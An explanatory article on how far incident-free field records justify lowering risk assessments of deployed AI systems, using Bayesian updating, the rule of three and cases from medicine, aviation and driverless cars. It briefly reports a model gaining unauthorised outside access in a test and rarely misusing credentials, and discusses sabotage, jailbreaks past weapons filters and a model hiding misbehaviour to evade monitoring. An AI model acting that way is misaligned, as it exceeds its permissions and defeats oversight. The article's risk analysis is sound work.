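# When field evidence should lower the risk assessment of a deployed AI system

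## What it means to lower a risk assessment on field evidence

A risk assessment of an AI system is a reasoned judgment about what harm it could do, how bad and how likely that harm would be, and what might prevent it. Developers write the first version before release, mostly from tests. Field evidence is what developers and regulators learn from real use after release. It comes from the millions of tasks people use the system for, user complaints, odd behaviour flagged by monitoring software, outside researchers' probes for faults, and occasional serious incidents.

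Field evidence is often just a lack of reported incidents. A system runs for half a year, nobody reports a serious incident, and someone proposes to rate it safer, drop a costly precaution, or release the next version because the last one had a good record. Each of these steps lowers the risk assessment. That can be right, because safeguards cost money and get in the way of legitimate users, and an assessment that could only go up would soon be useless. But a dangerous system also has a clean record until it first does harm, so the decision depends heavily on how strongly a lack of incidents indicates safety.

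### What a risk assessment contains

In safety engineering, risk combines the severity of a harm with its likelihood. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual process. Analysts estimate severity and likelihood, then compare the result with a limit the organisation set in advance. If the risk is over the limit, they add safeguards and estimate again. After release, they use monitoring to compare their predictions with what happened and revise their estimates.

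Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) is one example. It covers four threats, mainly as they concern Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's most capable released model. A shortened version of its summary follows.

| Threat | How the harm would come about | Main safeguards | Overall rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage | A model with wide access inside an organisation tampers with its systems or decisions | Internal monitoring, security controls, audits for dangerous goals | Very low but not negligible |
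| Automated research | AI speeds up research so much that it upsets the balance of power, or pursues dangerous goals of its own | Monitoring of research ability, checks for dangerous goals | Very low |
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Individuals or small groups obtain a weapon with AI help | Real-time filters, vetting of exempt users, protection against theft of the model | Very low but not negligible |
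| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Better-resourced teams build something worse than past pandemics | Monitoring of the model's abilities | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

The original table has no separate rows for severity and likelihood. Anthropic discusses them in the text, threat by threat and mostly in words. On sabotage, for instance, it gives priority to forms that would raise the chance of a global catastrophe by half or more. It considers such an outcome very unlikely if models cannot reliably do complex technical work and people review everything they produce, and "highly plausible" if models work like senior technical staff with little oversight. Likelihood therefore depends on how people use the model, which a developer learns only partly before release.

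The four ratings also have different grounds. The rating for automated research depends on what Opus 4.6 cannot yet do. The rating for known weapons depends heavily on the safeguards, because Anthropic is unsure whether the model could give an amateur significant help. The sabotage rating depends on several things, including the company's experience with earlier models in use. Months without an incident are far more relevant to the sabotage rating than to the automated research rating. If nobody has yet tried to run a research laboratory with the model alone, the absence of trouble from doing so provides no information about the risk.

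Tests, meanwhile, are becoming less informative, which makes it more tempting to rely on the field record instead. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.6 had saturated most of the company's automated evaluations of AI research ability, meaning that its scores were too high to rule anything out.

### Three decisions under one name

Lowering the estimate is a change of belief and nothing else. The February report contains a small example, which concerns universal jailbreaks: ways of prompting a model that get past its restrictions on a whole subject and not just on a single question. Anthropic had earlier forecast that highly effective, publicly known jailbreaks of this kind would be available against its weapons filters on one day in five to ten, or fewer. Over more than six months it learned of none, and it concluded that they are rare. This is the comparison of forecast and outcome that Ziosi and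 colleagues describe, and the evidence concerns the very quantity that the forecast was about. (The same passage has less welcome news. Jailbreaks that hired testers found in private took longer to fix than the company had hoped.)

Relaxing a safeguard changes the system that the risk estimate described. The "very low" rating for known weapons applies to a model behind filters. Anthropic says that without such filters, persistent weapons advice obtained through public jailbreaks would be a very significant threat. The low rating therefore can't justify removing the filters. That decision depends on the risk without them, and a record compiled with the filters running provides little evidence about that risk.

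Developers relax safeguards for other reasons too. Offline monitoring is software that reviews conversations after they have ended, with more time and computing power than a live filter has. In 2025 Anthropic presented it as a way to spot jailbreaks in real use and measure how fast users discover them. By February 2026 the company had "de-emphasized" it for weapons risks because the results were not actionable enough to be a priority. That may have been a sensible use of staff, but it was not an argument that the risk had fallen. Offline monitoring also provides evidence about the risk, so with less of it, another six months without detected problems would be weaker evidence of safety than the last six. The company's practice with its live filters is sounder. Before a significant change, it generally pays outside hackers to attack the new version, which tests the change directly.

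The third decision is to apply a model's low risk estimate to its successor. Anthropic reasons that people had used Claude Opus 4.5 and its predecessors so widely, including for some high-stakes work, that persistent dangerous goals would probably have produced warning signs. None appeared, and Opus 4.6 resembles Opus 4.5 in training and ability, so Anthropic concludes that it is very unlikely to have such goals either. Anthropic says this continuity argument holds only if the earlier model was similar in training and not dramatically less capable, and if people could observe its use well and searched thoroughly for problems.

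How strongly field evidence supports a lower risk assessment is disputed. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), by a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, covers a separate, nearly identical version of the sabotage analysis. METR agreed with the rating but said it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already spent weeks in public use without major incidents or dramatic new displays of ability. It gave much less weight to the record of Opus 4.5, because it judged the changes in scale and training between the two models too large for that record to provide strong assurance about Opus 4.6.

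Two months later, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) assessed Claude Mythos Preview. The company gave the continuity argument less weight because the jump in ability from Opus 4.6 was larger than the jumps between earlier releases. Although Mythos Preview appeared to be its best-behaved model so far, Anthropic rated the risk "very low, but higher than for previous models", since a more capable model can do more damage when it does misbehave. By August the company had raised its rating for this kind of threat from very low to low, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

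### How much a silence is worth

Bayes' rule shows how to revise a belief in light of evidence. Suppose that before release, an assessor assigns a prior probability of 10% that a system is dangerous. The assessor also thinks that a dangerous system would have had a 30% chance of showing a visible incident by now, and that a safe one would have shown none. If no incident has appeared, the assessor should lower the 10% to about 7%.

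Picture 1,000 systems that all looked like this one at release. A hundred of them are dangerous and 900 are safe. Of the dangerous ones, 30 have had an incident and 70 have been silent. The 900 safe ones have been silent too. The system in question belongs to the 970 silent ones, of which 70 are dangerous, and 70 out of 970 is about 7.2%. With D for "dangerous" and S for "silence", the same calculation reads:

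P(D | S) = P(S | D) × P(D) / [P(S | D) × P(D) + P(S | not D) × P(not D)]

= 0.7 × 0.1 / (0.7 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.9) ≈ 0.072

How much an observation changes the odds depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the observation is under one hypothesis than under another. Silence has probability 0.7 if the system is dangerous and 1 if it is safe, so the ratio is 0.7. Multiplying the prior odds of danger, 1 to 9, by this ratio gives 0.7 to 9, which is again a probability of 7.2%. A ratio close to 1 barely changes the odds.

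The length of the quiet period affects the formula only by changing the chance that a dangerous system would have shown signs of danger in that time. If that chance is 90% instead of 30%, the same quiet period lowers the assessor's estimate from 10% to about 1.1%. If it is 1%, the estimate falls only to 9.9%. To halve the original estimate, the chance has to be a little over 50%.

The example overstates how much silence should lower the estimate, because it assumes that safe systems never have incidents. If one safe system in ten would also have produced something that looked like the incident in question, silence is no longer certain even when the system is safe. The ratio then rises to about 0.78, and the assessor can lower the estimate only to 8.0%.

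### Frequent harms and catastrophic ones

For some harms, a dangerous system would almost certainly have produced incidents that people noticed. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.6 very rarely used login credentials in ways the user had not intended, or tried to force changes into the main copy of a codebase. Under heavy daily use, even very rare behavior produces cases, and staff see them. The developer can count these events per thousand tasks, release a corrected version and count again. A fall in the rate is good evidence for a lower risk estimate, provided that the tasks and the counting method have stayed the same.

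There is no such rate for a catastrophe. Terrorist attacks with chemical or biological weapons have been rare so far and have caused limited casualties, and Anthropic warns that a biological or chemical attack might come with few early signs. The company also expects an amateur's weapons project to take months. A model could therefore have been giving real help to such a project since its release while the record showed no harm, because the project was not finished.

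Even without the delay, a clean record lowers the assessment very little. Let "dangerous" mean that a system carries a 1% chance per year of contributing to a catastrophe, which would be an enormous risk for a commercial product. A dangerous system then has a 99% chance of getting through a year without catastrophe. After one such year, the assessor who began at 10% may go down to 9.9%. Ten such years, with nothing else changed, would bring the figure to about 9.1%. Because a catastrophe would do so much damage, differences between small probabilities matter even when the record can't reveal them. A one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of a disaster implies ten times the expected damage of a one-in-ten-thousand chance, but a clean decade is almost equally likely under either.

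Field evidence can still bear on catastrophic risk if smaller precursor events would come first, which depends on the threat. Anthropic thinks chemical attacks could reach catastrophic scale only by building up from many smaller ones, which would give people a chance to notice, but it does not expect the same of a pandemic pathogen. For sabotage, it relies on early attempts being clumsy, since a model trying to disable its monitoring would probably fail at first or write down its intentions where someone could read them.

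Anthropic acknowledges that a weakness in this reasoning is that a model might judge the risk of getting caught too high and do nothing suspicious for many months of public use. A clean record would then be as probable as it is for a safe model, so the likelihood ratio would be 1 and the record would not distinguish the two. Anthropic considers such a model very unlikely at the capability levels of early 2026, because it would expect less complete versions of this strategy to have visibly failed already, and because limited inspection of recent models' internals found nothing alarming. Both reasons are serious, but they do not depend on the model's own incident-free record, so a longer quiet period would not strengthen them.

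### Where the 30% comes from

The worked example assumed that a dangerous system had a 30% chance of producing an observable incident. For a real system, assessors have to justify that figure, starting with the amount of exposure, meaning use in which the incident could have happened. A million conversations about cooking provide no exposure to weapons risk. Where the exposure is relevant and can be counted, a rule of thumb called the rule of three gives an upper limit on the probability of an event that has not yet occurred.

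The weight of field evidence also depends on whether anyone would have noticed an incident. In January 2026, an early version of Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to a real outside system during a cybersecurity test that a misconfiguration had connected to the open internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company only discovered this in August, after a search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed the relevant batch. This happened in a test rather than ordinary use, but anyone listing incidents that spring would have unknowingly left it out.

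Even incidents that someone saw can be missing from the evidence. Customers who had a bad experience may have left without reporting it, and a developer may have withdrawn its worst-behaved versions, so the figures cover only the versions that remained.

The last question is whether future use will resemble past use. The 7.2% is a belief about one system under the conditions in which it ran. If next year's users give it longer tasks, wider access and less supervision, even a complete and accurate record of this year will describe different conditions from those the assessor now has to judge.

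## What a record of zero incidents can show

The 30% chance in the worked example depends on how often a dangerous system would cause an incident and on how much people have used it. If a dangerous system causes one incident per million uses on average, it has a 30% chance of having caused at least one after about 360,000 uses. The chance rises to 90% after 2.3 million uses and 95% after 3 million.

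Assessors rarely know how often a dangerous system would fail. Instead, they have zero-event data, a record of exposure in which nobody observed the harm. Statisticians therefore ask how high the incident rate could be before such a record became surprising.

### The rule of three

Let p be the probability of an incident in a single use. One use then passes without incident with probability 1 − p. If the uses are independent of one another, n uses in a row do so with probability (1 − p)^n. The higher p is, the less likely such a run becomes. By convention, statisticians reject any value of p that would give a clean run less than 5% of the time. The highest value they cannot reject satisfies

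(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p. So n × p ≈ 3, and

p ≈ 3/n

After 1,000 uses without an incident, the 95% upper confidence limit on the incident rate is about 3 in 1,000 uses. The same reasoning works for hours or miles. If incidents happen at a steady average rate of λ per hour, the chance of none in T hours is e^(−λT), and setting this equal to 0.05 gives an upper limit of about 3/T per hour.

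The 3 comes from the choice of 5%. For any confidence level C, the multiplier is −ln(1 − C).

| Confidence level | Multiplier | Upper limit after 1 million clean uses |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.7 | 0.7 per million |
| 90% | 2.3 | 2.3 per million |
| 95% | 3.0 | 3.0 per million |
| 99% | 4.6 | 4.6 per million |
| 99.9% | 6.9 | 6.9 per million |

The same record can give different "95%" upper limits on the incident rate, depending on the interval used. For 1,000 cases without an incident, a one-sided interval gives a limit of 0.30%. *Detecting a single event*, by the statistician Martin Bland, gives 0.37% because it uses a two-sided interval, which leaves only 2.5% at the upper end.

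The calculation depends on three assumptions: the uses are independent trials, the probability of an incident stays constant, and somebody notices every incident. Deployed AI systems can violate all three, usually in ways that put the true limit above 3/n. The count n must also include only the kind of use being assessed. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that drug-safety staff can apply the rule separately to age groups or to each sex. Each group then has its own, smaller n. If a model has had a billion uses without an incident but only 20,000 of them involved laboratory biology, the limit for laboratory biology is 1.5 per 10,000.

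### From surgery to drug safety

Hanley and Lippman-Hand made the rule well known in a 1983 medical article, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*, although versions of it were in print by 1975. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) retell the article's main example in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*. Radiologists have long used a contrast agent that causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. The first report on a new agent covers 167 patients, none of whom had such a reaction. The rule puts the upper limit on the new agent's risk at 3/167, or 1.8%, twelve times the known risk of the old agent. An agent exactly as risky as the old one would have a 78% chance of causing no serious reactions in 167 patients.

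As keyhole surgery spread in the 1990s, some surgical teams claimed to have no deaths or even no complications. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) examined well-known published series of keyhole appendix and gallbladder operations, none of which reported a major blood-vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. Using the rule of three, they calculated upper limits for the risk of such an injury that ranged from 0.4% to 12% across the series. They called it "premature or even irresponsible" to recommend an operation as the method of choice based on a single such series.

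The limit is the worst rate that fits the data reasonably well, and is a poor substitute for a best estimate. Winkler and his co-authors faced this problem when the newborn daughter of one of them became the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. By the rule of three, the test's false-positive rate could be as high as 3 in 13,000. Treating that limit as the actual rate put her chance of having the disorder at 1.8%. Using their best estimate of the rate, which also drew on expert opinion, put it at 5.3%. Using the supposedly cautious limit therefore made the danger look smaller. A developer could make the same mistake by assuming the highest plausible false-alarm rate for monitoring software that has never raised a false alarm, and then dismissing its first real warning.

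### The same record at the scale of a popular model

If people have used a model a billion times without a serious incident, the upper limit on the incident rate is three per billion uses. Even at that low rate, the next billion uses would produce three incidents on average, with a 95% chance of at least one. If use grew tenfold, the average would be 30.

The size of the record drops out of this calculation. The upper limit on the expected number of future incidents is

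3 × (future uses / past uses)

so for the next equal amount of use it is three, whether the record covers a thousand uses or a trillion. This is awkward for a product that is growing fast. If use doubles every six months, the coming six months will contain about as much use as the whole period since launch. For as long as the doubling continues, a clean record alone can never bring the limit for the next half-year much below three incidents.

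The true number may well be zero, but whether the developer could accept three incidents depends on the harm. Three lost documents in a billion uses would be a trivial harm, and the developer could sensibly move staff to other problems. But a limit of three offers no reassurance if an incident means a model helping someone build a weapon that kills thousands. To bring the limit down to 0.01 expected catastrophes over the next year, the developer would need a clean record 300 times as large as next year's use, which would take 300 years if use stayed constant.

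### How many miles a driverless car would need

The known death rate of human drivers is a natural benchmark for driverless cars. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were no worse than human drivers. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

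| What the developer wants to show, at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than that of human drivers, with no event during the test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles | 1.6 million miles |
| The true rate to within 20%, if it is close to the human rate | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles | 51 million miles |
| Rate 20% lower than that of human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles | 65 million miles |

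Showing that the death rate is below a limit takes 275 million miles, but measuring it to within 20% takes 8.8 billion. For the measurement, researchers have to observe about 96 deaths, which at the human rate would take that many miles. The 100-car fleet would need 400 years to drive that far.

Even the figure of 275 million miles is optimistic, because it assumes no deaths. Cars as safe as human drivers would cause three deaths over that distance on average, so they would have only a 5% chance of completing it without one. Cars ten times as safe would have about a 74% chance. A single death would raise the multiplier from 3.0 to 4.7, so the same claim would need about 435 million miles.

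Short records are especially weak evidence. Google's test cars covered about 1.3 million miles between 2009 and 2015 and had 11 crashes, none of them fatal. That record supports an upper limit of about 230 deaths per 100 million miles, more than 200 times the human rate.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not demonstrate safety by test-driving alone before putting cars on sale. After release, a commercial fleet such as Waymo's accumulates miles much faster than test cars can. The mileages in the injury and crash columns are also more attainable, since a modest fleet can cover a few million miles in months. Developers of AI systems can similarly use frequent, minor failures as evidence, but a low rate of minor failures is evidence of a low rate of disasters only if the two have common causes.

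### Failure rates too low to demonstrate

Aviation engineers had faced this problem decades earlier. A common requirement for critical aircraft systems is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this is not excessive, because it still leaves about a 10% chance of at least one catastrophic failure of the system across 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years.

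They then asked what failure-free running could show. Take an observer who knows nothing about a program except that it has run for t₀ hours without failing. On their model of such ignorance, the chance that it runs for a further t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without an incident, there is an even chance of another 1,000 incident-free hours and a one-in-eleven chance of another 10,000. An even chance of a billion more requires a billion incident-free hours already observed, which would take one machine about 114,000 years. Anyone who claims that level of reliability after a few thousand hours of testing is relying almost entirely on what they believed before the test.

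In the same year Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached the same conclusion at NASA by starting from single inputs. If a program handles K inputs per hour and fails on each with probability p, its chance of failing at least once in t hours is

1 − (1 − p)^(Kt) ≈ 1 − e^(−Ktp)

A flight-control program might handle ten inputs a second. To have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, it can fail on at most about 3 inputs in a million billion. Testers would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see one failure in a system that just met this standard. They would wait 114 years with 10,000 copies running side by side.

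Fixing faults as they appear does not help enough, because the frequent ones appear first and the rare ones remain. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A single customer would almost certainly never meet a particular fault of that kind, but it would cause an error about twice a year across 10,000 machines running continuously.

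Butler and Finelli found an exception. If a system receives only one input a month in service, and testers can run and check each input in a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls from 1.14 million years to 16 days. Some uses of AI are closer to this case than to flight control. If a model advises on a few large decisions a year, for example, testers could run it on many realistic versions of them beforehand. Someone would still have to judge whether each answer was right, which may take far longer than producing it when the decision is difficult.

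In their 2011 retrospective, *"Validation of ultra-high dependability…" – 20 years on*, Littlewood and Strigini objected to readers who thought they had set a fixed numerical limit on the dependability anyone could demonstrate. The limit depends on the system and on how much evidence people can practically collect, and cheaper computing had already moved it by making long simulated tests possible. With such tests, they wrote, doubts about the test itself matter more, such as whether the software that checks the answers is trustworthy.

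A record of zero incidents can support a lower estimated failure rate for a popular AI model than for aircraft software in testing, because the model can accumulate far more hours of use. If 100 million people each use a model for ten hours, the developer has a billion hours of exposure. But the failure rate per hour that society can tolerate also falls as total use grows. One catastrophe per billion hours is a strict standard for a small fleet of aircraft, but for a product used for billions of hours a year, it would mean several catastrophes a year on average.

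### Why a million requests may not be a million trials

So far every use has counted as a separate trial. But people often ask AI systems for similar things, and automated software may send the same request thousands of times a day. If 1,000 business customers each send a model 1,000 nearly identical requests without an incident, the log holds a million clean uses, and the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3 incidents per million uses.

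Now suppose that the model handles each customer's requests either all correctly or all wrongly. The log then contains only 1,000 trials, one per customer, and the limit is 3 per 1,000. If 1,000 new customers arrive with tasks of their own, we could expect up to three of them to get a wrong result every time, which would mean 3,000 incidents instead of three. Correlated failures come in clusters separated by long periods without incidents, so a clean record is more likely than the formula implies, even when the average failure rate is high.

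Failures are likely to bunch together because all copies of a model share the same learned parameters, and therefore the same flaws. Some inputs are also harder than others. Littlewood and Strigini describe this effect in programs that separate teams wrote for the same task. When one program failed on an input, the others were more likely to fail on it too. A long series of successes on easy requests is therefore weak evidence about hard ones, however many copies produced it.

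Statisticians can adjust for this. If a record has n answers in groups of m similar requests, and ρ is the correlation between outcomes in the same group, the effective number of trials is roughly

n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Every answer counts in full when ρ is 0, and each group counts as a single answer when ρ is 1. The assessor cannot estimate ρ from a record with no failures, because every outcome in it is the same, and has to estimate it from tests in which the model did fail.

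### From failures per query to expected incidents

Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, gave four language models about 90 prompts from an existing safety benchmark, covering 18 categories of risk. Each model answered each prompt three times in the ordinary version of the test and 100 times in the stress test, at the same low-randomness setting.

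For every model, some prompts that had looked safe after three answers produced failures in a hundred answers. This is unsurprising because three clean answers to a prompt rule out only failure rates above 63% under the exact form of the rule of three, while a hundred rule out rates above about 3%.

The stress test produced 9,000 answers per model from only 90 prompts. If all 9,000 had been clean, the upper limit on the failure rate would have been 0.03% assuming independent answers, but about 3.3% if answers to the same prompt always succeeded or failed together. With a mild correlation of 0.1, the 9,000 answers would be equivalent to around 830 independent ones, for a limit of about 0.4%. Broadwater treats independence as a working approximation and warns that correlation would make the resulting uncertainty estimates too optimistic. When he compares failure rates across randomness settings,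 he accounts for the repetition by resampling whole prompts to calculate the margins of error.

He multiplies the failure rate by the number of queries to get the number of incidents. The table gives his results per 100,000 queries for two small models whose parameters anyone can download, Google's Gemma 3N E4B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B.

| What counts as a failure | Gemma 3N E4B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|
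| Harmful answers | 5,361 | 1,262 |
| Harmful answers and other failures to refuse | 19,504 | 1,715 |
| All of these and incoherent answers | 19,504 | 7,821 |

Gemma has between 2.5 and 11 times as many incidents as GPT-OSS, depending on the definition of an incident. A developer's report of "no incidents" depends just as much on the definition, so its meaning is unclear until the developer gives one. Clustering of incidents in time doesn't change the averages in the table, but it does change how far the count in a particular month can be from them.

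These rates apply to prompts that testers chose because a safe model should handle them with care, and most real queries are unlike these prompts. If one real query in 1,000 resembled them, 100,000 queries would lead to about five harmful answers from Gemma and one from GPT-OSS.

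## Why lowering an estimate takes more evidence than raising it

Suppose an assessor cannot tell whether a system causes one incident per million uses or one per billion, and people use it 100,000 times. If the rate is λ incidents per use, the probability of no incident in n uses is about e^(−nλ), and the probability of exactly one is about nλe^(−nλ).

| Observation in 100,000 uses | Probability at one per million | Probability at one per billion | Likelihood ratio |
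|---|---|---|---|
| One incident | 9.05% | 0.01% | 905 to 1 for the higher rate |
| No incident | 90.5% | 99.99% | 1.1 to 1 for the lower rate |

An assessor who began at even odds would raise the probability of the higher rate from 50% to 99.9% after the incident, but would lower it from 50% only to 47.5% after the run without an incident. Getting back to even odds after the incident would take about 6.8 million further uses without another one, or 68 times the original record.

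Silence was likely at either rate, so the assessor learns little from it. Before the 100,000 uses begin, there is a 95% chance that the estimate will fall by 2.5 percentage points and a 5% chance that it will rise by about 50. These changes cancel out on average, so the calculation is not biased towards raising the estimate. If a developer is already certain of six quiet months and plans to lower its estimate after them, it should either lower it now or admit that it will learn nothing from those months.

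Anthropic's decision to raise its sabotage rating shows how quickly an estimate can rise. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August report, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) notes that Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents, although it thought its arguments probably still supported the old rating. Anthropic also retroactively reclassified its February risk as "low", so the incidents changed its view of a period that had looked quiet at the time.

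### When the gap narrows

The 905 to 1 ratio depends on comparing two rates that differ by a factor of 1,000. The table holds the higher rate at one per million and raises the lower one towards it.

| Lower rate | One incident in 100,000 uses favours the higher rate by | 100,000 quiet uses favour the lower rate by | Further quiet uses needed to cancel the incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per billion | 905 to 1 | 1.11 to 1 | 6.8 million |
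| 1 per 10 million | 9.1 to 1 | 1.09 to 1 | 2.5 million |
| 1 per 2 million | 1.9 to 1 | 1.05 to 1 | 1.3 million |
| 1 per 1.1 million | 1.09 to 1 | 1.01 to 1 | 0.95 million |

With λ₁ for the higher rate and λ₂ for the lower, the total number of quiet uses that balances one incident is

ln(λ₁/λ₂) / (λ₁ − λ₂)

As the two rates converge, the number of incident-free uses needed to offset one incident approaches 1/λ₁, the average number of uses between incidents. Each incident then changes the odds only slightly, and an ordinary interval without one reverses the change. The asymmetry is therefore mild for frequent, minor failures, where the developer is usually asking whether a rate has fallen by a tenth or a half.

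The time needed to offset an incident also depends on how quickly uses accumulate. A model with ten million relevant uses a day would reach 6.8 million incident-free uses in less than a day. But if the question is whether the model causes one catastrophe per billion uses or one per trillion, offsetting the evidence from a single catastrophe would take about 6.9 billion uses without another, or nearly two years at the same rate.

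An incident carries this much weight only if it is genuine. Suppose that, whatever the true rate, 100,000 uses have a 1% chance of producing a false report that investigators cannot tell from a real one. A report then favours the higher rate by only about 10 to 1. Investigating an incident properly can therefore be worth more than observing millions of further uses. A developer who raises an estimate because of an unexamined report may soon have good reason to lower it.

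### What a wrong revision costs

Assessors may also want more evidence before relaxing a safeguard than before adding one, because removing a necessary safeguard can permit irreversible harm, while adding an unnecessary one wastes money and turns away legitimate users.

Let P be the probability that the system is dangerous, L the loss from removing a safeguard it needed, and B the benefit forgone by keeping one it did not need. Removal has the better expected result only if P × L is less than (1 − P) × B, which means

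P < B / (B + L)

If wrongly removing the safeguard and wrongly keeping it are equally harmful, the developer can remove it once danger is less likely than not. If wrongly removing it is 100 times as harmful, the probability of danger has to be below about 1%. An assessor who starts at 10% would then need to see no visible incidents over a period in which a dangerous system had a 91% chance of causing one. If wrongly removing it is 1,000 times as harmful, that chance has to be 99.1%.

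How heavily to weigh the harm is partly a moral question. Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2015), in *Regulating Ambiguous Risks*, discuss it for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines. If patients survive with probability s without a drug, and the drug saves a proportion i and kills a proportion r, they score it as

s + i − wr

The weight w is how much worse it is to kill a patient with a drug than to let one die for lack of it. At w = 1.5, a drug that saves 15% of patients and kills 10% does as much weighted harm as good. Viscusi and Zeckhauser would set w at 1 and simply maximise survival. They think the FDA gives too much weight to deaths its approvals cause, partly because it wants to avoid blame. Commercial AI developers may have the opposite incentive, since they pay for safeguards and earn money when they relax them.

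Viscusi and Zeckhauser also argue that uncertainty can be a reason to go ahead. Suppose one drug is known to kill 1% of patients and another is equally likely to kill 2% or none. They look equally risky at first. But if early use reveals whether the second drug is harmless, doctors can keep using it only if it is, so it is the better choice over several years.

Relaxing a safeguard on trial requires that any harm appear early and that someone act on it. Drug regulators sometimes learn of serious harms after approval. Of 548 new drugs the FDA approved between 1975 and 1999, 45 later acquired the agency's warning for serious or life-threatening effects, and 16 left the market. The same reasoning supports relaxing an AI safeguard on trial when the likely harm is a corrupted file or a rude answer, but not when the first visible sign of harm could be a catastrophe.

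### Updating from a partly specified prior

Comparing two rates does not show how probable each was before the record began. When the data contain no incidents, the risk estimate depends heavily on that prior. Winkler and colleagues return to the new contrast agent that had caused no serious reactions in 167 patients. They suppose that, before seeing the data, an assessor expected a risk of 0.15%, the same as the old agent's, and was 95% sure it was below 0.75%. They fit a beta distribution, a standard family of curves for probabilities, to those two judgments. The 167 patients without a serious reaction then lower the expected risk to 0.022%, about a seventh of the starting figure.

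Other priors fit the same two judgments. Suppose the assessor sees a 95% chance that the risk is 0.118% and a 5% chance that it is 0.75%. The average is again 0.15%, but 167 patients without an incident now lower it only to 0.13%. The fitted beta distribution lowers the average further because it puts about two-thirds of its probability on a risk below one in a million, a judgment the assessor never made.

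Conservative Bayesian inference is a way to avoid such accidental assumptions. The assessor states only the part of the prior that the evidence supports, for example 90% confidence that the failure probability is at most some small number. Infinitely many complete priors fit that statement, and the method finds the one that gives the least support to the claim in question. This worst-case prior has to be consistent with what assessors believe, but they do not have to believe the prior itself, as *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) explains.

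Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, prove the result for driverless cars. Let θ be the prior confidence that the failure probability is at most ε, the target the engineers were aiming for. After n uses without a failure, the lowest justifiable confidence that the failure probability is at most a less demanding limit p is

θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

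The worst-case prior behind this assumes that every good system has a failure rate of exactly ε, the highest a good system may have, so a record without failures is the weakest possible evidence that a system is good. It also assumes that every bad system has a failure rate barely above p, where it is hardest to tell from an acceptable one.

An assessor is 90% confident that a model fails at most once in ten million uses, and wants to claim that it fails at most once in a million. In the least favourable case, there is a 90% chance that the model fails once in ten million uses and a 10% chance that it fails just over once in a million, so confidence in the claim starts at 90%. After a million uses without a failure, the first possibility has weight 0.9 × e^(−0.1) ≈ 0.814 and the second has weight 0.1 × e^(−1) ≈ 0.037, which raises the confidence to 0.814/0.851, or about 95.7%. Other starting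 points give quite different results.

| Quiet uses | Starting at 10% | Starting at 50% | Starting at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 10.8% | 52.2% | 90.8% |
| 1 million | 21.5% | 71.1% | 95.7% |
| 3 million | 62.3% | 93.7% | 99.3% |
| 10 million | 99.9% | 99.99% | 99.999% |

The formula applies only when the limit p is higher than ε. No amount of use without incident can justify a claim stricter than ε, because the assessor gave no reason to believe anything better. The formula also shares the assumptions of the rule of three, including that uses are independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) addresses the case where they may not be.

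θ, the prior confidence that the system is as good as intended, is the hardest input to justify for an AI model. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on simulation, verification, and how often similar systems with similar checks turned out to be as good as intended. Their most favourable example assumes that self-driving cars have a simple safety mechanism with no machine learning, so engineers can verify it by conventional means. With 90% prior confidence that these cars are a hundred times safer than human drivers, 69 million miles without a death are enough for 95% confidence that they are at least as safe as human drivers. With only 10% prior confidence, it takes 476 million miles. The rule of three, which uses no prior, gives 275 million.

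By the formula of Zhao and colleagues, if one death occurred after those 69 million miles, the assessor would need roughly another 1.5 billion miles without a death to restore the same claim. Their example allows good cars to have a death rate as low as one per million billion miles. The worst-case prior assumes all good cars have that rate, so a single death is overwhelming evidence that this car isn't one of them. If the assessor could justify a minimum rate of one death per thousand billion miles instead, the extra distance needed would fall to about 850 million miles. Allowing for the possibility that a system is almost perfect therefore makes its first failure more damaging to the case for safety.

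### When caution produces optimism

Zhao and colleagues warn against using one pessimistic prior for every question. The prior that is worst for one question is not the worst for another, so substituting one for the other always makes the estimate too optimistic.

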